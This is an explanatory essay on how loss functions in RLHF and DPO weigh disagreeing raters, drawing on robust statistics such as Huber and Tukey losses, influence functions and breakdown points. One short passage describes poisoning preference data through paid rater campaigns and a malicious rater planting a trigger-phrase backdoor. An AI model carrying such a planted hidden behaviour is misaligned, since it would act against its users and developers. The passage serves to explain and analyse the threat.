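# How the shape of a loss function decides whose preferences count in alignment training

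## How people's comparisons train a language model

A large language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This teaches it grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. It does not reliably teach the model to be helpful, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Developers therefore add a further stage, alignment training, in which they adjust the model towards the replies that people favour.

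Most of the evidence about what people favour comes from comparisons, in which a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two drafts than to write an ideal answer, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy.

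Raters disagree with one another, but the developer fits a single model to all their choices. The developer does this with a loss function, a formula that measures how badly the model fits each comparison. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Two developers who train on the same choices with different loss functions can get models that suit different people.

### From a click to a change in the model

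Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on replies from many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's reply. The training example consists of the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. The rater may have cared about the right name, liked the caveat, or just preferred a longer answer, but the example doesn't record the reason or how strong the preference was.

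The usual next step is to train a reward model, a second network that gives a reply to a prompt a single numerical score. Engineers commonly build one from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs the score. Ouyang and colleagues did this at OpenAI for InstructGPT, whose training pipeline became the standard one. Their raters, about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine replies at a time. Nine ranked replies make 36 pairs, so one rater's ranking for one prompt could add 36 comparisons to the data.

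To learn scores from choices, the developer has to assume some link between the two. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring reply a 70% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every reply's score doesn't change these chances. The formula also has no term for the rater, so using it means assuming that all raters share the same underlying preferences, as Liu and colleagues point out.

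The margin, m, is the score of the reply the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. It is positive when the model ranks the two replies as the rater did and negative when it ranks them the other way. Under Bradley-Terry, the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of σ(m), and the standard loss is −log σ(m), which is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2.

Training then changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A comparison's effect on a step depends on how steep the loss is at that comparison's margin, and the size of this slope is the comparison's pull. For the standard loss, the pull equals 1 − σ(m), the probability the model had given to the option the rater did not choose. The pull is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so at those margins a comparison from a rater who disagrees with the model has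 about seven times the pull of one from a rater who agrees with it.

So far only the reward model has changed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model now stands in for the raters. The language model writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards the high-scoring replies. The algorithm maximises

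average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to give odd replies that score well only because the reward model is flawed. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so if the reward model had missed some group's preference, the language model could not learn it at this stage.

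Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best possible language model gives each reply its reference probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives β times the logarithm of a ratio, the reply's new probability over its reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share that last term, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. The margin becomes

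m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

where π is the probability under the language model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference model. In this version the margin measures how far training has raised the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this margin into the same loss, −log σ(m), and trains the language model on it directly. Each step raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same pull as before. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the language model could degenerate.

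The log-ratios can get large. With β at 0.1, the fitted probability of a comparison reaches 70% only once training has shifted the odds between the two replies by a factor of about 4,800. In a long reply, small changes to the probability of each token can produce a shift this large, because the reply's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

People often call this whole family of methods "RLHF." In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prefers "preference fine-tuning" as the umbrella term and distinguishes DPO and related methods because they take gradient steps directly on the preference data.

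For the question of whose preferences count, the two routes have the same structure. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, wrote it in general form:

minimise the average of f(m) over all comparisons

The margin can be a difference of reward scores or a difference of log-ratios, and many functions can serve as f. The main requirement is that f slopes downward at m = 0, so that when the two responses are tied, training moves the model towards the rater's choice. The standard loss above, −log σ(m), gives the method called DPO, a hinge gives SLiC, and a parabola gives IPO. These losses differ most when the margin is far from zero.

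### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose a user describes a plan to leave a steady job and put all their savings into a café, and asks whether this is wise. One reply is a blunt no, with reasons. The other is more cautious and sets out the considerations, then suggests talking to an accountant. A hundred raters compare the two. Seventy choose the blunt reply and thirty choose the cautious one.

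Let d be the score of the blunt reply minus the score of the cautious reply. The 70 comparisons have a margin of d and the 30 have a margin of −d, so the average loss on this pair is

0.7 × f(d) + 0.3 × f(−d)

Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer response A to response B, and the other 30 prefer B. The model has a single score difference for the pair, d, which is A's score minus B's. The loss for each person is f(margin), where the margin is d for the 70 and −d for the 30. If f always falls as the margin grows, any change in d that fits the 70 better fits the 30 worse. The shape of f determines the value of d that minimizes the total loss.

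The conflict also affects scores for replies that have nothing to do with the café, because a reward model computes every score from the same parameters. Thirty clicks for caution here can raise the score of hedged replies to a question about chest pain, and seventy clicks for bluntness can lower it. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the size of this effect for a single training step. After a small step on one example, the model's prediction on a second example changes by approximately the learning rate times the product of three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and the label on the first example, the similarity of the two examples (how far their outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way), and an adjustment for what the model currently predicts on the second. Ren builds up from single steps to longer stretches of training.

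In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this competition harms a minority. They had GPT-4 simulate two groups of users with different preferences, trained one reward model on the mixture, and varied the ratio of the groups. The table shows the share of each group's choices that the reward model predicted correctly.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
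|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority occurs by the time the majority-to-minority ratio reaches 2:1, which is close to the café split. Between 1:1 and 2:1, the reward model's accuracy rises about six points for the majority and falls more than twenty for the minority. At 2:1 and above, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. Simulated users with assigned tastes are probably more consistent than real people, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

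A smaller experiment in the same paper is more troubling because the minority lost out unnecessarily. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews from preference data in which 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity. The majority barely cared about length, so a short, positive review would have satisfied everyone. Standard RLHF with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews. When the researchers instead trained for the worse-off group, the reviews were both positive and short.

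Which preferences a model learns depends on how easily the replies can be told apart, as well as on how many people hold each preference. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), researchers used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two behaviours at once. The loss fell faster for the behaviour whose replies were easier to distinguish, and the researchers warn that a subtler but important behaviour may suffer. A minority whose preference is hard to detect in the text may therefore be at a disadvantage both because it is small and because its preference is subtle.

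### Who the thirty might be

Disagreement on this scale is ordinary. InstructGPT's contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports about the same figure. If every pair were equally contested, 73% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16. Two raters drawn at random from the café hundred would agree only 58% of the time, so the café question is somewhat more divisive than the average pair. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

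The 30 raters may sincerely believe that a person about to risk their savings deserves care, and would choose the same way tomorrow. Raters like this, whose sincere choices differ from the majority's, are dissenting raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets where several people had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, though this figure is uncertain because the team sorted the causes by hand and agreed only moderately on the results. They concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste, not error. Their reward models barely distinguished pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. One model, trained on pooled labels, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when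 raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when some raters significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other.

The 30 may instead have misread the question, clicked the wrong button, or hurried because they are paid per item. Their comparisons would then be mislabelled, meaning that they don't record what the raters prefer. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how far each comparison moves a reward model and used the estimates to flag 100 suspicious comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset. Human annotators judged 47 of them mislabelled. The 100 were chosen because they looked wrong, so 47% is not a good estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset. The annotators were also not the original raters, so some of the 47 may record real preferences that the annotators didn't share.

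The last possibility is a campaign, in which someone who wants the model to hedge on financial questions recruits or pays 30 people to choose replies that hedge. Their comparisons are poisoned examples, meant to change the model's behaviour regardless of what the raters prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a worse version, in which a malicious rater plants a hidden behaviour in the model by favouring harmful replies whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. The survey treats careless mistakes, poisoning and honest disagreement as separate problems, and observes that current methods model differences among raters as noise, so that "the majority wins".

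Real data will often mix these cases. If a random one in ten raters mistakenly votes against their own preference and everyone else votes sincerely, a recorded split of 70 to 30 corresponds to true preferences of 75 to 25. About a quarter of the 30 recorded votes for caution are then mistakes.

In each case, the training set contains the same 30 copies of one prompt and two replies, with the cautious reply marked as chosen. The loss depends on each comparison only through its margin, which is the same for all 30, so they all exert the same pull on the model. If they are slips, a loss that reduces their pull brings the model closer to what the raters want. If they are sincere, the same loss discards the view of nearly a third of the people the developer consulted. If they are part of a campaign, any pull they keep helps whoever organised it.

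## How far one rating can move an estimate

Statisticians worked out how to limit the effect of a bad observation decades before anyone trained a language model on people's choices. Their theory, robust statistics, started with plain numbers, where a reader can check every step by hand.

Suppose ten raters score a reply from 1 to 10. Eight give it a 7 and two give it a 1, and the developer wants one number for the reply. The ordinary average is 5.8, although no rater gave a score within a point of that.

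### Four losses, one set of scores

The mean is the solution to a minimisation problem. Take a candidate value t, measure each score's error u = x − t, charge u²/2 for it, and look for the t with the lowest total charge. That t is the mean. If some other function ρ replaces the square, the same procedure gives a different summary of the same scores. An M-estimator is any summary of this kind, the value of t that minimises

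ρ(x₁ − t) + ρ(x₂ − t) + … + ρ(xₙ − t)

The M stands for "maximum-likelihood type". At the minimum, the sum of ψ(xᵢ − t) is zero, where ψ is the slope of ρ. As with comparisons, the size of the slope is a rating's pull, so the upward and downward pulls balance at the estimate.

With squared loss, a rating's pull equals its distance from the estimate. When the estimate is 5.8, each of the eight high ratings pulls it up with a force of 1.2 and each of the two low ratings pulls it down with a force of 4.8, so the total is 9.6 in each direction. The two low ratings balance the eight high ones because they are four times as far from the estimate.

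Absolute loss is |u|, so every rating pulls on the estimate with a force of 1, however far away it is. At any t below 7, eight ratings pull up and two pull down, so the estimate rises to 7, the median.

Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a paper from 1964, constructed estimators that lie between these two. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and straight for large ones, with a threshold k where the pieces join:

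- h(u) = u²/2 when |u| ≤ k
- h(u) = k(|u| − k/2) when |u| > k

The slope of the Huber loss is the residual u, clipped at k and −k. With k = 1, each of the two low ratings pulls on the estimate t with the maximum force of 1, while each of the other eight pulls the other way with a force of 7 − t. These forces balance when 8(7 − t) = 2, so t = 6.75. As k rises from near zero to 4.8, the estimate for these ten scores falls from about the median to the mean, following 7 − k/4. At larger values of k, no rating is far enough from the estimate to be clipped, so the estimate stays at the mean.

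John Tukey's biweight loss goes further and lets the pull die out completely:

- ρ(u) = (c²/6) × [1 − (1 − u²/c²)³] when |u| ≤ c, and c²/6 beyond
- ψ(u) = u(1 − u²/c²)² when |u| ≤ c, and 0 beyond

With c = 4, a rating's pull grows until the rating is about 1.8 points from the estimate, then shrinks to zero at 4 points and stays there. Statisticians call a loss like this redescending. If the search for t starts near 7, the two ratings of 1 are six points away and have no pull, so the estimate stays at 7.

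The next table adds three variations on the same scores. In one, a software fault records the two low scores as −100. In another, four of the ten raters give a 1, and in the third, six do.

| Estimate | Two at 1 | Two at −100 | Four at 1 | Six at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8 | −14.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Huber, k = 1 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.33 | 1.67 |
| Median | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Tukey, c = 4, started near 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

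The software fault ruins the mean and leaves the other three estimates unchanged, which is the usual argument for robust statistics. In the last column, six of ten raters now say 1, but the Tukey estimate is still 7 because a search that starts at 7 gives no weight to the ratings at 1. It would stay at 7 even if nine of the ten said 1. The total loss is lowest at 1, but a search that moves downhill in small steps can't get there from 7. In the original eight-to-two case, a search that starts below about 3.5 ends at 1, the minority's rating. Squared, absolute and Huber losses are convex, meaning that they have no separate low points where a search can get stuck, so the starting point doesn't affect the final estimate.

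### Influence and breakdown

Pull is a property of the loss alone. How far the estimate actually moves also depends on how firmly the other ratings hold it in place. Hampel put the two together in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), which treats an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data and takes its first derivative. Mix a small share ε of new ratings, all at the value x, into the existing ones. Divide the change in the estimate by ε, and let ε shrink:

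IF(x) = limit of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here F is the distribution of the existing ratings, δₓ is a distribution with every rating at x, and T is the estimate computed from a distribution. This derivative is called the influence function. Min and colleagues used a version of it, adapted to neural networks, to find suspicious comparisons in Anthropic's dataset.

For an M-estimator, the influence function is ψ(x − t) divided by the average of ψ′, the slope of ψ, over the existing ratings. The numerator is the new rating's pull, and the denominator is the resistance. For the mean, the resistance is 1, so the influence of a rating at x is x − 5.8, which has no limit. If 1% of the ratings are −100, the mean drops by 1.06. For the Huber estimate, the pull can't exceed 1, and the resistance is 0.8 because only the eight raters within a point of the estimate contribute to it. The influence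 is therefore bounded at 1.25, and the same 1% at −100 lowers the estimate by about 0.013.

A bounded influence can still be large. When ratings follow a smooth curve, the influence of a rating on the median is 1/(2f) in either direction, where f is the density of ratings at the median. If few raters sit in the middle, f is small and the influence is large. Suppose six raters give a 7 and five give a 1, and then one of the six switches to a 1. The mean falls from 4.27 to 3.73, the median from 7 to 1, and the Huber estimate with k = 1 from 6.17 to 1.83. The robust estimates are therefore very stable when a rater who already disagrees gives a more extreme rating, but very unstable when a rater switches between two camps of similar size.

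The influence function describes the effect of small additions to the data. For large ones, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far if those values can be set to anything. A single rating can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n for n ratings, which approaches zero as n grows. The breakdown point is one half for the median and for the Huber estimate with a fixed threshold. On a scale from 1 to 10, nobody can enter −100, and one rater among ten can shift the mean by at most 0.9, so the limits of the scale provide some of the protection of a robust loss. The scores that a reward model learns from comparisons have no such limits.

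Norman, Weinberger and Levy (2022), in *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution*, show why no estimator can reliably recover the true value when half of the observations are corrupted. If the true value is 1 and a corrupter replaces half of the observations with −1, half of the data are at 1 and half at −1. The data are the same if the true value is −1 and the corrupter replaces half with 1. No estimator can tell these cases apart, however much data it has.

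Tukey's loss doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because its resistance to outliers depends on how tightly the good data cluster compared with c. Suppose three raters give a 1 and seven others give 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The mean is 5.2 and the median is 5.5. With c = 1, the total Tukey loss is lowest at 1, since that is the only value on which several raters agree. A strongly redescending loss puts the estimate in the densest group of ratings, which can be a minority's if the majority's ratings are more spread out.

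### The error distribution behind each loss

Choosing a loss amounts to assuming a distribution of errors. Suppose each score is a true value plus a random error u with probability density p(u). Maximum likelihood estimates the true value as the one that makes the observed scores most probable. If the errors are independent, this is the same as minimising the sum of −log p(u). So the loss ρ and the density p determine each other through ρ(u) = −log p(u) plus a constant.

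Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, call mean squared error the canonical choice for regression and note that it follows from Gaussian noise with the same spread for every observation. The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−u²/2), so its negative logarithm is u²/2, up to a constant. The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−|u|), which gives absolute loss. Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom gives the loss ((ν + 1)/2) × log(1 + u²/ν), which becomes log(1 + u²) for the Cauchy distribution, where ν = 1.

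| Loss | Charge for an error u | Pull at distance 6 | Pull at distance 107 | Error distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | u²/2 | 6 | 107 | Gaussian |
| Huber, k = 1 | quadratic up to 1, then straight | 1 | 1 | Gaussian centre, Laplace tails |
| Absolute | size of u | 1 | 1 | Laplace |
| Cauchy | log(1 + u²) | 0.32 | 0.02 | Cauchy |
| Tukey, c = 4 | levels off at 2.67 | 0 | 0 | none on an unlimited scale |

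A heavy-tailed error distribution, one that leaves a good deal of probability far from the centre, goes with a loss that rises slowly. An error of 6 is about 15 billionths as likely as an error of zero under the Gaussian curve, 1/400 as likely under the Laplace, and 1/37 as likely under the Cauchy. The corresponding losses are 18, 6 and 3.6. If large errors are common, one of them is weak evidence that the estimate is wrong, so the estimate needn't move much.

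The Cauchy loss is redescending, meaning that a rating's pull on the estimate falls back towards zero as the rating gets further away, but the loss itself keeps growing without limit, more and more slowly. For the original ten scores, a search that starts near 7 gives an estimate of 6.96. Moving the two low ratings out to −100 raises it to 7.00 after rounding, because they have less pull from further away. Tukey's loss has both a vanishing pull and a ceiling, which is the stronger condition. It doesn't correspond to any error distribution on an unlimited scale, because a loss that levels off would make all distant errors equally likely, and those probabilities couldn't add up to one. They can on a scale from 1 to 10, where the loss describes honest ratings clustered around the true value, plus a flat background of ratings that could have landed anywhere.

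This mixture of good data and some rubbish is the field's founding model. Norman and colleagues write it as (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is the distribution the analyst wants to learn about, Q is any distribution at all, and α is the contamination rate. Huber showed in 1964 that when P is Gaussian and the contamination is symmetric with a given rate, his estimators have the smallest worst-case variance in large samples among a broad class of estimators. If there is no contamination and the errors are Gaussian with unit spread, the Huber estimate with k = 1 needs only about 11% more data than the mean for the same precision, while the median needs about 57% more.

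### When the low scores are sincere

People have known about outliers for at least two thousand years, according to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, which tells the story of the siege of Plataea in 428 BC. The trapped Plataeans needed ladders as tall as the enemy's wall. In Thucydides' account, many of them counted the layers of brick, and although some miscounted, they trusted that most would get it right. They were correct to ignore a count that was far off, because the wall had only one height and a soldier who got a very different number had made a mistake.

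Robust statistics assumes that there is one true value and that a point far from the rest is probably an error. When both assumptions hold, and errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the mean, the median and the Huber estimate all estimate the same number and differ only in precision, so more data brings them together. When raters disagree, more data may not close the gap. If eight thousand raters give a 7 and two thousand give a 1, the mean is 5.8 and the median is 7, just as they would be with eight raters and two. The mean and the median measure different things, and the analyst has to choose which to estimate.

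The choice of threshold depends on the same assumption. Norman and colleagues set theirs large enough that every clean observation stays in the quadratic part of the Huber loss, so clipping affects only corrupted ones. This requires knowing in advance how far a clean observation can stray. If a sincere rater could give anything from 1 to 10, their rule requires a threshold of 9, which makes the Huber estimate equal to the mean. The method can therefore limit the influence of corrupted ratings without clipping honest ones only if someone already knows that honest raters don't differ much.

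Norman and colleagues have a more hopeful result for regression, where the aim is to learn how the score depends on features of the item. If the features average zero, a Huber-based training procedure keeps its expected prediction error within a bound proportional to 1/((1 − α)√T) after T observations, for any contamination rate α below 1, so it can recover the truth even when most of the data are corrupt. This guarantee requires the corruption to be unrelated to the features of the item being rated. A rater who takes two points off everything meets that condition, but one who takes off six points whenever a reply mocks their religion does not, because the deduction depends on what the reply says. Sincere disagreement is nearly always about something in the reply, so the guarantee covers the raters whom a developer would least mind ignoring.

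Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, describe a Yahoo! Music dataset in which users chose which songs to rate from one to five stars. One star was the most common rating, followed by five stars, and neither group can reasonably be read as a mistaken version of the other. They want to protect against fake accounts, and they object to squared loss because corrupted ratings with large errors can dominate the fit. But they are also wary of standard outlier detection, which may remove an entire category, such as all the one-star ratings. They recommend fitting with a robust loss instead, but whether this avoids the problem depends on the loss. Huber's loss gives every rating some pull on the estimate. Tukey's loss, with c = 4 and an estimate of 7, gives no pull to any score of 3 or below, so it can also exclude entire categories.

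Now suppose the scored reply is a joke about a small religion, and the two low scores come from the only two raters who belong to it. The mean of 5.8 reflects how strongly they object. It is the right summary if the scores measure something that can sensibly be added across people, such as harm or benefit, and if a 1 from one rater means about the same as a 1 from another. The median of 7 shows only that more than half of the raters scored the joke 7 or above, and it would still be 7 if the two had loved the joke. The Huber estimate of 6.75 depends on how many people object but not on how strongly, since each of the two lowers it by the same amount whether they gave a 1 or a 4. The Tukey estimate reflects only the scores of the eight raters who don't belong to the religion.

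These differences change which reply wins. Suppose the same ten raters all give a 6 to a second, milder joke. The second joke has the higher mean, 6 against 5.8, but the first has the higher median, Huber estimate and Tukey estimate. A developer who picks a robust loss to guard against careless clicks has also chosen, perhaps without noticing, to rank a joke that eight people like and two detest above one that everybody finds fine.

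Limiting the influence of each rating can make sense even when every rating is sincere. Morgenthaler (2007), in *A survey of robust statistics*, traces the field's origin to the realisation that a conclusion sometimes rests on one or a few observations. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Some raters give a 1 to anything they dislike and others never go below 5, so the mean gives the first group more influence for no good reason. A cap on each rating's pull makes their influence more equal, but it does so by ignoring how strongly people say they feel. That is a loss if the two offended raters mind more than the other eight enjoyed themselves.

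This case is harder to make for a redescending loss, which doesn't treat raters equally. The two offended raters gave the joke a 1, and the Tukey estimate stayed at 7. They could have lowered the estimate only by understating their objection. If they had given the joke a 5, it would have dropped to about 6.7.

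## The two tails of a preference loss

A rating of 1 is six points from an estimate of 7, so it is clearly an outlier. A comparison records only which option was chosen, so how extreme it looks depends on the model's own scores.

Comparisons also differ from ratings in that the direction of the error matters. A rating can fall above or below the estimate, and the losses of robust statistics treat both directions alike. In a comparison, a margin of −5 means the model strongly favors the response the rater rejected, while a margin of 5 means it strongly favors the one they chose. A preference loss can therefore have two quite different tails. The left tail determines how strongly a comparison affects training when the model's ranking contradicts the rater's, and the right tail determines what effect the comparison has once the model predicts the rater's choice.

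The table lists eight losses. The pull is −f′(m), so a positive pull moves the model towards the reply the rater chose and a negative pull moves it away. Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian variable, and φ is its density.

| Loss | f(m) | Pull | At −5 | At 0 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−m) | exp(−m) | 148 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 2(1 − m) | 12 | 2 | −8 |
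| Probit | −log Φ(m) | φ(m)/Φ(m) | 5.2 | 0.80 | 0.0000015 |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 1 − σ(m) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below m = 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cauchy link | −log(1/2 + arctan(m)/π) | 1/[(1 + m²)(π/2 + arctan m)] | 0.195 | 0.64 | 0.013 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(m))² | 2σ(m)(1 − σ(m))² | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.00009 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(m)) | σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

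The Savage loss comes from *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos), which uses exp(2m) instead of exp(m). This only changes the unit of the margin. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes the sigmoid loss for preference training. Doubling any of these losses doubles all its pulls, which is like raising the learning rate, so the useful comparison is between numbers in the same row.

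### Raters the model contradicts

Under the exponential loss, one rater whom the model contradicts at a margin of −5 has as much pull as 148 undecided comparisons, which have a margin of 0. The equivalent number is 6.5 under probit, 6 under squared loss, 2 under logistic and 1 under hinge. Under the Cauchy link, the contradicted rater has less than a third of the pull of a single undecided comparison. The fraction is about 1/19 under Savage and about 1/38 under the sigmoid loss.

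The gap is wider at a margin of −10, where the exponential pull is about 22,000, the squared pull is 22 and the probit pull is 10.1. The logistic and hinge pulls are still about 1. The Cauchy pull has halved, and the Savage and sigmoid pulls have shrunk by a factor of about 146.

A loss whose pull keeps growing as the fit gets worse helps the raters the model fits worst. A few raters whose taste differs sharply from everyone else's can keep the model from drifting away from them, but a single careless click that contradicts a confident prediction has just as much influence. When the pull levels off, the number of raters matters more, because past a certain point a rater's weight stays the same however far they are from the model.

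A redescending loss favors raters who already agree with the model or nearly do. The pull peaks at a margin of about −0.43 for the Cauchy link, −0.69 for Savage and exactly 0 for the sigmoid loss. Training then responds mostly to comparisons where the model scores the two responses about equally, and a rater who disagrees a little moves the model more than one who disagrees a lot. When the large disagreements are sincere, the people whom the model serves worst have little influence on it.

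### The noise behind the left tail

Three of these left tails follow from assumptions about how people choose. Suppose a rater's liking for each reply is the reply's score plus a random error, and the rater picks the reply they like more. The probability of the recorded choice is then F(m), where F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors, and maximum likelihood gives the loss −log F(m). At a very negative margin, F(m) is the probability that the errors outweighed a large gap in scores, and the loss rises as that probability falls.

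- With Gaussian errors, which L. L. Thurstone assumed in 1927, F(m) shrinks roughly like exp(−m²/2). The loss grows like m²/2 and the pull like |m|.
- With Gumbel errors, a skewed distribution often used for maxima, the difference follows a logistic distribution, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out. F(m) shrinks like exp(m), so the loss grows like |m| and the pull approaches 1.
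- With Cauchy errors, F(m) shrinks only like 1/(π|m|). The loss grows like log |m| and the pull falls like 1/|m|.

Gaussian noise would make someone pick a reply scored five points lower than the other about once in 3.5 million comparisons, logistic noise once in 150, and Cauchy noise once in 16. As with ratings, the more often noise produces such a choice, the less the scores need to move in response. Part of this contrast comes from the units. Dividing the margin by 1.7 brings the probit curve close to the logistic one near zero and cuts its pull at −5 from 5.2 to about 1.9, but the pull still grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative.

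It is hard to tell which assumption fits people. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the Gaussian and logistic models as the two widely used in reward modelling. Once rescaled, they differ noticeably only in the tails, where there are few comparisons to tell them apart.

*Learning from Aggregate Observations*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment suggesting that the wrong tail can lead to very large errors. They trained regression models only on which of two items had the higher value. On two housing datasets, a linear model with the Gaussian link had error variances of about 1.5 million and 197,000, against 23 and 21 with the logistic link. They suspect that the values being predicted were heavy-tailed. But the Gaussian link did better on most of their other datasets, and with boosted decision trees it did better even on these two, so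 the result is evidence of one kind of failure, not a general case against the Gaussian link. They also note that the Cauchy link's heavy tails could make learning more robust.

The noise distribution can also be learned from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve that turns score differences into probabilities, and reports better predictions for football, baseball and tennis. Learning the curve can make the fit non-convex, so it may not reach the best solution. The curve also consists of straight pieces, some of them flat, and a comparison inside a flat piece has no pull. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) instead fits the noise with a mixture of three Gaussians. The mixture can closely match the logistic curve in the middle, but its tails remain Gaussian,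 so the pull of a badly contradicted rater eventually grows as it does under probit. Both methods are flexible where there is plenty of data, but the shape of the far tail, which determines how outliers are treated, still comes mostly from the method.

The amount of noise matters as well as its shape. If the noise is q times as large on some prompt, the logistic probability becomes σ(score gap/q), and a rater's pull on that gap can't exceed 1/q. In DPO, raising the parameter β has the opposite effect. If ρ is the difference between the two log-ratios, so that m = βρ, then the pull on ρ is β(1 − σ(βρ)), which can't exceed β. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows for a closely related loss that raising β strengthens updates from contradicted comparisons and makes the pull of satisfied ones fade faster. With β = 1, a rater at ρ = −5 pulls 148 times as hard as a rater at ρ = 5, but with β = 0.1 only 1.6 times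 as hard. Tuning β for average quality therefore also changes how much more an objection counts than an endorsement.

### A bounded pull and an unbounded loss

The logistic loss is unbounded, but its slope is bounded. At a margin of −5 the loss is about 5, and at −50 it is about 50, while the size of the slope rises only from 0.993 to about 1. In this respect it resembles Huber's loss rather than Tukey's. A rater whose preference the model contradicts keeps influencing training at nearly full strength however far the model moves away, and the loss keeps growing. The Savage and sigmoid losses never exceed 1, even when the model completely contradicts a rater. Once the loss is close to 1, moving further away adds almost nothing to it.

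Even a bounded slope limits only the pull on the margin, not the difference between the two replies' features. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the DPO update for a model that is linear in a set of features. The parameter step in that update is proportional to the pull multiplied by the feature difference. At the same margin, a comparison between two very different replies therefore moves the parameters further than one between near-identical replies, an effect statisticians call leverage.

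### Raters the model already satisfies

At a margin of 5, the logistic, exponential, probit, Cauchy, Savage and sigmoid losses still pull weakly toward the reply the rater chose. Hinge loss stops pulling at a margin of 1. Squared loss pulls away from the chosen reply at a margin of 5. Its pull there is −8, as strong as its pull toward the chosen reply at a margin of −3.

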